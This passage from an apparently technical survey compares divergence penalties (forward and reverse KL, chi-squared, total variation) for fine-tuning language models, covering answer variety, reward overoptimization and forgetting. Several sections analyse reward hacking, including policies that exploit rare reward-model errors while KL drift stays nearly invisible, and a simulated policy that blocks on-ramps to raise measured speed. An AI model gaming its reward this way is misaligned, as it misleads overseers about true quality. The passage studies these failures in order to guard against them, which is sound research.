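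Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested the idea on tasks with checkable answers. They start from the common observation that reinforcement learning on such tasks raises first-try accuracy but lowers the chance of getting at least one right answer in many tries, sometimes below the base model's. Their method, DPH-RL, samples eight answers from the base for each training prompt and sorts the prompts by how many of those answers are correct. It applies ordinary reinforcement learning, with no drift penalty, to prompts the base can't solve reliably. For prompts the base nearly always solves, it uses only a divergence loss, computed on correct answers saved from the base.

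With forward KL, minimizing this loss is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the base's own correct answers, since the base's probabilities don't change. The model therefore keeps training on answers it could already produce.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset called Bird to write database queries, then tested it on Bird and another dataset, Spider. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

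| Training | Bird, 1 try | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 1 try | Spider, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

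On Bird, reverse KL and forward KL are nearly equal, and both keep more many-try accuracy than training with no penalty. On Spider, DPH-RL is clearly better with either of its divergences, though it still falls well short of the base at 16 tries. The gap between forward and reverse KL is wider on maths, which none of this training covered. The many-try average there is 60.4% for the base, 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, which does worse than no penalty.

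DPH-RL also did better than reverse KL in training on math problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the many-try average was 70.4% with forward KL, 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon and 68.0% with reverse KL. With Llama, it was 54.4% with forward KL and 49.6% with reverse KL, compared with 55.1% for the base model.

These comparisons change more than the direction of the KL. Li and colleagues describe sorting prompts as part of their own method, but not of the reverse KL baseline. Without this sorting, when they used all the data for both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon loss, 16-try accuracy on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the base, but first-try accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Most of the method's apparent ability to improve accuracy without losing variety therefore comes from choosing which prompts to protect.

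Some evidence suggests that direction matters too. The paper also tested α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL to forward KL. As the divergence moved closer to forward KL, 16-try accuracy on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% to 83.6%, and forward KL reached 85.7%.

This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues and with the theorem about large reward gaps. Both describe a penalty that competes with a reward on the same prompt. DPH-RL applies its divergence to prompts with no competing reward, so even a weak divergence loss can take effect.

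Li and colleagues' explanation does conflict with that theory. They argue that reverse KL is mode-seeking and so forces the policy toward a single high-probability solution. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty makes correct answers more likely as a group and keeps them in the same proportions to one another as in the base model. The chance of at least one success in 16 tries should therefore go up on every training prompt. If it goes down, either training has not reached the best policy or the gains have not carried over to new problems. Rehearsal could plausibly help with both, whichever divergence supplies it.

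### An experiment that favours reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite on maths. Their method, FRPO, corrects the omission in token-level losses described earlier by penalizing each token for the drift of the tokens that follow it as well as its own. In one test, they compared the two directions of KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using k3-style estimates of both and measuring success within 16 tries.

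Reverse KL did better on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 84.8% to forward KL's 75.6%. Forward KL did better on the 2025 AIME competition, where it scored 18.9% to reverse KL's 11.8%. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps the model's choices more random than is useful for maths. That would be less surprising for first-try accuracy, but extra variety should help most when the model gets many tries.

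This conflicts with DPH-RL, which improved many-try accuracy on maths with forward KL. The evidence for reverse KL is weaker because it comes from one small model, and another detail of the method had a larger effect than the direction of the KL. Subtracting an average from the reverse KL term lowered the MATH500 score from 84.8% to 68.3%, below both forward KL runs.

The two methods also measure forward KL on different answers. DPH-RL uses answers saved from the base, while FRPO computes forward KL at each token of new answers from the tuned model. By the chain rule, these per-token values add up to the forward KL of whole answers only when they are averaged over the base's answers. If the tuned model has almost stopped using some approach, its own answers will rarely include it, so FRPO's estimate will rarely reflect the loss. The answers saved from the base still include that approach.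 Forward KL may therefore protect variety in practice only when it is measured on the base's own answers. A direct test would run both directions of KL on the same prompts and the same saved answers.

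## Which measure limits the damage when the reward is wrong?

Of the divergences commonly used as penalties, chi-squared guards against the widest range of reward errors, but its guarantee is often too loose to help with long answers. Reverse KL gives a much tighter guarantee if large errors are rare enough under the base model, but no guarantee otherwise. Learned rewards have errors that a model can exploit, whereas most of the experiments on variety used rewards that check an answer directly.

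### How true quality rises and then falls

In their 2022 work on scaling laws, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked both scores as the tuned model moved away from its base. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

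"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fitted the gain in gold score with d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is √KL and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL where it peaked under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

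The identity for KL(π‖π\*) given earlier leads to a limit on the gain. Since a KL divergence is never negative, every policy π and every β above zero satisfy

average reward under π ≤ β · KL(π‖π0) + β log Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers. Measure r from its average under the base, so that the left side is the gain. The reward has light tails (the technical term is sub-Gaussian) with scale σ if log Z is at most σ²/(2β²) for every β. A bell curve with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. The gain is then at most β·KL + σ²/(2β), and choosing β = σ/√(2·KL) gives the smallest limit:

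gain ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that no training algorithm can beat this limit, because the limit depends only on how the reward is distributed under the base model. With a KL divergence of 2 nats, reward can rise by at most 2σ, and with 8 nats, by at most 4σ. The limit also explains why the proxy scores in the 2022 experiments grew roughly as √KL.

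The same argument applies to the reward's error, which is the proxy score minus the true quality. If the error has light tails, drift can raise its average by at most the error's own σ times √(2·KL), and the rest of any gain in score is an improvement in true quality.

Suppose true quality and error follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. A budget of 2 nats can raise the score by 2.83, and half of that gain is in true quality. More optimization keeps raising true quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if true quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no maximum, then true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero.

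The decline in the 2022 curves must therefore have another cause, such as errors that depend on the answer's quality. Mroueh reproduces the decline, but mostly by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL.

### Drift under best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers from the base, makes a useful yardstick because its drift has a simple formula. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the base's answers, and no two answers tie, its likelihood ratio is N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm gives

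KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Mroueh proves that this is an upper limit under more general conditions, including some with ties, and derives matching limits for other divergences. The maximum-ratio figures follow from the formula for the ratio, which never exceeds N.

| N | Total variation | Reverse KL | Maximum-ratio | Chi-squared | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
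| 100 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 49 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 499 | 992 |

Reaching a KL of 10 nats with best-of-N would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. But *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that as answers get longer, the average reward of best-of-N approaches the highest that any policy can achieve with a KL of at most log N. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens.

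### When almost no KL buys unlimited reward

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base, some policy has an average reward above any given target and a KL below any given limit. One such policy raises the total probability of answers that score above some high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average reward by about c. The policy's KL from the base is about (c/t)·log((c/t)/q), where q is the base's probability of scoring above t. With heavy tails, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

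For example, suppose a reward model overstates one answer in 10³ by 10 points, one in 10⁶ by 100 points, one in 10⁹ by 1,000 points, and so on. It is right about all the others, and its errors are unrelated to quality. Each row below raises the average score by 10 points by promoting a single kind of error:

| Size of the error | Base probability | Tuned probability | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
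| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

True quality doesn't improve in any row. By the last row, KL is so low that true quality, if it has light tails, can't have changed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. A developer watching KL would see almost no drift, even though the score had risen sharply. Unlike KL, chi-squared rises with the error, increasing tenfold each time the error does.

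With such a reward, the usual penalized objective has no best policy, because some policy can always score higher at less KL. Training may not find these policies, though. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that reward and KL are more likely to grow together. They worry more about a fixed KL budget, because once the average score is high, making the errors more extreme raises the score more than keeping the answers good does.

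A maximum reward prevents unlimited gains, but a tuned model can still raise its score while drifting little from its base. If scores in the example stopped at 100, a 10-point gain would still require a divergence of only about one nat.

Other ways of optimizing have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that keeps only the answers scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, very high scores nearly always come from very large errors, so the average quality of the kept answers falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

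### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also roughly followed a bell curve, but it was unclear whether the larger model's did.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token strings that the larger model would score highly. The highest-scoring string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Giving it as 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 but increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13 nats, so KL works well against this kind of flaw.

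This is reassuring, but only about two fairly small models from 2024 or earlier. In the example above, 16,000 samples would contain about sixteen 10-point errors and almost certainly no 100-point error, so the search is the more important evidence. Both tests also measured the score rather than its error, which is what matters. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

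### The chi-squared guarantee

Chi-squared gives a limit that doesn't require light tails. Let e(y) be the reward's error on answer y, with average ē and standard deviation s under the base. Tuning changes the average error by

Σ π0(y) (w(y) − 1) (e(y) − ē)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is √χ², and that of e − ē is s, so

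change in average error ≤ s√χ²

In the heavy-tailed example, s is about a third of a point, so raising the average error by 10 points takes a chi-squared of at least 900. The policy that does this with the smallest chi-squared gives the 10-point error in about 90% of its answers, so anyone who read a few would notice. Its reverse KL is about 6 nats, so KL would also reveal this policy, but chi-squared rules out the subtle ones too.

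Each measure limits the damage under a different condition on the error:

| Measure | Condition on the error under the base | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Its largest and smallest values differ by R | The average rises by at most R·TV |
| Reverse KL | Light tails with scale σ | The average rises by at most σ√(2·KL) |
| Chi-squared | A finite standard deviation s | The average rises by at most s√χ² |
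| Maximum-ratio | A finite average size | The average size grows at most e^D-fold |

The conditions get weaker going down the table, but the measures get harder to keep small. When drift is small, 2·KL is about χ², so the middle two limits roughly agree if the error follows a bell curve. When drift is large, KL gives a much tighter limit if its condition holds. For example, when χ² is 10,000, KL is at most 9.2 nats, so a light-tailed error can rise by at most 4.3σ, while the χ² limit is 100 standard deviations.

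### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on the same inequality. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulator example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as the cars behave like human drivers. A policy that optimizes speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

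Let g be the rise in the proxy reward, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base. Their theorem is

true gain ≥ (g − √(1 − ρ²)·√χ²)/ρ

The proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder's average can rise by at most √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

The guaranteed gain in true reward disappears after a small amount of drift. Suppose the proxy score follows a bell curve, its correlation with the true reward is 0.9, and the policy is the best one under a reverse KL penalty. A proxy gain of 1 standard deviation then requires 0.5 nats of divergence and guarantees a true gain of 0.48. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at 1.4 nats, or at less than 0.3 nats if the correlation is 0.5.

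For a system that acts over many steps, the χ² in the theorem compares the states and actions that the two policies visit, which Laidlaw and colleagues call their occupancy measures. The penalty in RLHF compares only the actions chosen in a given state, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time kept its actions close to the base policy's but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based on actions alone cannot guarantee a gain in true reward.

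The experiments covered five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
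| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

Any penalty is far better than none, but what the penalty compares usually matters more than which divergence it uses. In the glucose simulation, comparing only actions gave no improvement and comparing states and actions together gave a large one, while switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference. Chi-squared had a big advantage only in the gridworld. For the chatbot, whose whole answer counts as one action, chi-squared led by 0.13, which is less than the 0.27 spread of the KL runs. The "true reward" in the chatbot experiment was a larger reward model.

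Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is

true gain ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²)

In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, this raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.48 to 0.53. But both formulas reach zero at the same point, where g = √(1 − ρ²)·√χ², so the new formula doesn't let a policy safely drift any further.

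Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in the earlier method. It estimates likelihood ratios with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and that network was undertrained, so the policy still visited states and actions that the base never did. Training the network more reduced this. Their own policies had better worst-case rewards and roughly competitive true rewards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for every possible reward can make a policy too cautious, and that nobody knows the correlation in advance. The 2024 experiments avoided that problem by choosing the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers can't do without knowing the true reward.

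### Coverage and χPO

Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared to learning from a fixed set of preference pairs, as DPO does. The pairs come from the base model, so they contain little information about answers the base rarely gives. The paper measures how well the data cover the tuned model's answers with a coverage coefficient, C, which is the average of w over those answers. A high C means poor coverage. C equals 1 + χ², so it is 1 for the base and about 2 for model B. If a fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base's answers, its average error on the tuned model's answers is at most ε√C, by Cauchy–Schwarz again.

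One objection to KL is that it lets the likelihood ratio between the tuned model and its base grow exponentially in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio can reach about 22,000. Adding a chi-squared term limits it to about 11.

An example with four answers and n preference pairs shows how much the choice of penalty can matter when the reward is wrong. The base model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. The fourth answer is also worthless and takes the remaining probability. About 14% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then rate the worthless one higher. In that case, with 10,000 pairs and β = 0.05, a model tuned with the KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time, compared with 0.05%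 with the chi-squared term.

KL works in this example if β is larger. At β = 0.11, each worthless answer that matters gets only about 1% of the probability. But the paper reports a more complex construction in which DPO fails for every β.

The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log w with w + log w:

−log σ( β(w₊ + log w₊) − β(w₋ + log w₋) )

It also clips the expression inside σ to a fixed range. The new term w comes from chi-squared, and the log w comes from the KL term that the derivation needs.

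Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coverage and n is the amount of data. If C doubles, the same guarantee therefore takes about twice as much data. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C of any policy the model could represent, even when the comparison policy is close to the base.

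The constant contains e^(2R), where R is the largest reward, and at R = 5 that factor alone is about 22,000. The best β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. The proof also assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The paper shows that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee for preferences in general.

The experiments used Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method beat a baseline.

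| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much harder to break, which is valuable to anyone who can't afford to tune β carefully. It isn't clearly better at its best. In the first row the gap is well within the noise. The comparison also favours χPO, because the same β means a stronger penalty. Near w = 1 its penalty is twice DPO's, and the gap widens as w grows. DPO with a larger β might have held up over four passes, but the table has no such run.

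### Reasons to keep KL

Chi-squared's guarantee is very weak for long answers. The earlier model, with 0.01 nats of KL at each of 1,000 tokens, has a chi-squared of about 400 million, so the limit on the average error is 20,000 standard deviations. The KL limit allows a light-tailed error to rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations. Estimates of chi-squared from samples also tend to be far too low.

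The limit on the damage also requires the error to have a finite standard deviation. If the probability of an error fell only with the square of its size, the standard deviation would be infinite, and so would the limit. Real scores are finite, but rare errors can still dominate the standard deviation, and an estimate from samples would then miss them.

A penalty that blocks rare bad answers also blocks rare good ones. In the earlier three-answer example, the chi-squared penalty would have held the best answer to 3.5% even if the reward had been perfect.

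Some theoretical results support adding chi-squared to KL. Wu and colleagues study a model that, in each round, generates answers, collects preferences on them and refits its reward. For a wide class of f-divergence penalties, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. The class includes forward and reverse KL and the mixture of KL and chi-squared, but not plain chi-squared or TV.

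The choice of divergence changes only a constant, the largest value of 1/(w·f″(w)) over all answers. This constant measures how much a small error in an answer's reward can change its probability, in proportional terms. It is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for the mixture and for Jeffreys, and equal to the largest likelihood ratio for forward KL. For the mixture, it is the largest value of 1/(1 + 2w), which approaches 1 if any answer's probability has fallen close to zero, so the guaranteed advantage over KL may be tiny. The analysis also scores each penalty on its own penalized objective, so a smaller shortfall needn't mean better answers. The experiments are simulations with ten possible answers.

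Tests on language models are few and mostly small. The χPO test used a model with 1 billion parameters, and the chatbot test by Liu and colleagues used a proxy reward model with only 70 million. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, worked with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding chi-squared improved their theoretical guarantee in the same way as it did χPO's, but they found that it could make training numerically unstable. The main method they tested at that scale uses the ordinary KL penalty.

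## Which measure best predicts what a tuned model forgets?

Forward KL has predicted forgetting best so far, but it was only slightly better than reverse KL, and the only direct comparison used a small image classifier. In language models, the link between KL and forgetting has ranged from strong to absent.

Forgetting here means a drop in scores on tasks that the tuning didn't cover. A developer can test for it directly, but a language model has many abilities that no one has thought to test. A drift measure that predicted forgetting from the new task's prompts alone would therefore be very useful.

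### A contest on a small image task

Shenfeld and colleagues needed many fully trained models, which would take too much compute with language models, so they used a small network that classifies images. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2 and 8 are all correct, so many different output distributions are equally good, as with a language model's answers. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing, with 500 images of each. Then they trained it on parity alone and tracked the decline in its clothing accuracy.

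Some runs used GRPO, and others used supervised labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Each method produced about 500 models, using different learning rates and checkpoints saved partway through training. For each measure of drift, a quadratic curve was fitted to predict forgetting from that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

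| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 (straight-line) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The table leaves out chi-squared, Jeffreys, Wasserstein and the maximum ratio.

The ranking may partly reflect which measures can keep rising as training continues. Suppose the base gives each of the five even digits 20% for a picture of an even digit. Supervised training then pushes the network towards answering 0 every time. When the other four digits are down to 1% each, forward KL is 2.1 nats, reverse KL is 1.4 and TV is 0.76. When they are down to 0.01% each, forward KL has risen to 5.8, while reverse KL is only 1.6 and TV 0.80, both close to their limits. If clothing accuracy is still falling at that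 stage, only forward KL can still rise much as it falls.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare the measures on language models. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and reported a fit only for forward KL, with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the looser fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

They measured drift on the new task's prompts in both settings, which is convenient but indirect. A provable limit on forgetting, like the one in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), requires the KL on the old task's prompts. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter, although it measures drift in internal representations instead of output probabilities. Of three methods, the one with the least drift on generic inputs forgot nearly twice as much as the next, but drift on the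 old tasks' inputs did track forgetting.

### The oracle test

To check that forgetting depended on KL, Shenfeld and colleagues built an "oracle" set of labels for the parity task, drawn from the distribution closest to the base among all those that are always correct. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This experiment is the best evidence in the paper because it changes the drift by changing the data, not the training method.

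It doesn't show which measure is right. The oracle was built to minimize forward KL, but the solution is the filtered model described earlier (the base with its wrong answers removed), which also minimizes reverse KL.

Among policies that give only correct answers, the filtered model minimizes every f-divergence from the base. For any such policy, the likelihood ratios of the correct answers average 1 divided by the base's accuracy. Since f is convex, the average of f is smallest when the ratios are all equal, as they are in the filtered model. (Forward KL is infinite for an always-correct policy if the base is ever wrong, so only its finite part can be minimized. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing policies at a fixed success rate below 100%.) The oracle test therefore supports staying close to the base by any of these measures.

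### Replications in language models

*TMS* (2026) supports the original finding. Across the training methods it compared, forgetting rose steadily with KL from the base on new-task prompts. Both were low for GRPO and the paper's own method, and high for supervised methods.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link. They measured forward KL in small Llama and Qwen models tuned on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between supervised training and GRPO, which always had the lowest KL and forgot the least. They ran two kinds of supervised training, one on the base model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds, the model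 with the larger KL forgot less.

A given KL also corresponds to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. After GRPO on the arithmetic game, the Llama model had a KL of 71 and had lost nothing. The Qwen model, after supervised training on general knowledge, had a KL of 3 and had lost 14 points.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from a set of synthetic news documents and a set of biomedical documents. They then correlated KL per token on the training documents with the decline in two skills the models already had.

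| Model and documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six tuned models, so it would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The biomedical documents also did less damage, which left less variation to explain. This is too little data to refute the law, but if the law held as tightly here as on the parity task, it should have shown up more clearly.

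Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report the most direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their reinforcement learning model kept more of its old skills than their supervised model, despite a larger forward KL from the base. They measured that KL on the old tasks, where it should work best. They argue that forgetting depends on whether internal circuits survive, and their reinforcement learning model kept about 68% of the attention heads in the base's circuit, against 52% for the supervised one. But they tested a single 3-billion-parameter model and give no KL values, so it is hard to know how much weight the result deserves.

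Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from samples of the models' outputs, failed to predict forgetting in a small test. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two tuned models were almost equally far from the base by this measure, but one had a retention ratio of 0.83 and the other 0.95.

Some of the apparent gap between methods comes from the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) repeated several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On tool use, the supervised model then scored 1 point lower on the new task but kept 9 points more of its old abilities. In the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from supervised training, it now matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

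Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require testing old abilities. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes distinguished the harmful settings from the safe ones. They didn't try KL on the new task's prompts, which also wouldn't require testing old abilities. Their runs would test it well because the algorithm stays the same while the forgetting varies widely.

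### Why training by reverse KL can forget less

Supervised training, which minimizes a forward KL, usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is commonly said to minimize a reverse KL. This doesn't contradict a link between low forward KL and little forgetting, because the KL being minimized measures distance to the training target, not drift from the base. When supervised training teaches the parity network to answer 0 for every even digit, the forward KL from the labels to the model falls from 1.6 nats to almost nothing, while the forward KL from the base to the model rises from zero to more than 5 nats. Reinforcement learning would not push a network to change if it already gave only correct answers.

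Chen and colleagues illustrate the paradox with bell curves. The ideal result has a large peak for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. They measure forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old peak, and they stopped each run once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

A model with one peak has to stretch or move to cover the new task. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak when trained by forward KL, and 0.70 when trained by reverse KL. A model with two peaks can move the spare one. Training by reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while a model trained by forward KL lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. When the new task was far from the spare peak, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

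They attribute the two-peak result to reverse KL being mode-seeking. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses the same kind of model and points to a simpler cause, the difference between the two objectives' targets. Its forward KL target contains only new data, while its reverse KL target includes the old behaviour.

Suppose old and new answers don't overlap, and the model gives old answers a total share s. The forward KL from the new data to the model then contains the term

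−log(1 − s)

This is 1.39 nats when s is 0.75, and it reaches zero only when s does. Training therefore eliminates the old answers even if the model already fits both groups perfectly. If the target instead gives old answers a share a, both directions of KL are smallest at s = a. The target, not the direction of the KL, therefore protects the old answers. Mixing old examples into the supervised data has the same effect. If old examples make up a tenth of the data, the old answers end with a tenth of the probability.

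These models explain less about real training than they seem to, because they have old and new answers compete for probability on a single prompt. A language model's old tasks mostly use different prompts, which neither kind of training includes, so the forgetting must come from changes to the shared weights. A KL penalty can't be the main protection either, since Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused about as little forgetting without one, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

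Training on the model's own answers is a better explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the base. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks generally don't meet, but experiments also support the explanation. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. Training on other models' right and wrong answers caused forgetting similar to that of supervised training. Chen and colleagues got most of the benefit by regenerating the supervised data from the current model at the start of each pass.

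### What would show that forward KL causes forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why drift on a new task damages old skills. They did find that training steps with a larger KL tended to point in the direction that worsens clothing recognition. This is a correlation, and a high learning rate could produce both. But the learning rate can't fully explain the correlation, because a high rate also enlarges the weight changes, and their size predicted forgetting poorly.

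A better experiment would change forward KL while holding its rivals fixed, and the parity task makes this easy. Assume again that the base gives each of the five even digits 20%, and train two networks on labels that are always correct:

| Labels for even digits | Forward KL | Reverse KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits equally often, the fifth once in 10,000 | 1.34 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| One digit half the time, the other four equally often | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

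If forward KL drives forgetting, the network that has almost dropped a digit should forget far more than the network that favours one digit. If reverse KL drives it, the two should forget about equally. If TV drives it, the network that favours one digit should forget more.

For language models, Padmanabhan and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on the news documents. With Qwen2.5-3B, the penalty reduced the drop in maths scores from 13 points to 1, though the model also learned less of the news. With Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in instruction-following scores grew from 17 points to 20. These results provide little evidence about cause because we don't know how much the penalty lowered KL in each case. A proper trial would report that reduction, compare models with equal scores on the new task, and check whether forgetting fell by as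 much as the fitted curve predicts.

Another useful test would be to raise forward KL harmlessly, for instance by training a model never to use the word "however". Forward KL would be very large because the base model uses the word often. If the tuned model kept its old skills, a large forward KL could not be enough on its own to cause forgetting.

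## Should drift be measured in meaning instead of probability?

An f-divergence can treat replacing "safe" with "secure" the same as replacing "safe" with "unsafe". Wasserstein distance can count the second change as larger, but its accuracy depends on the measure of difference between words that it uses. The measures people use today often put opposites close together.

### A transport problem with four words

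Take the picture of a small cat again, with four possible words. Two tuned models move away from the same base:

| | Base | Kitten model | Table model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| kitten | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| table | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Reverse KL from base** | | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| **TV from base** | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Wasserstein from base** | | 0.13 | 0.31 |

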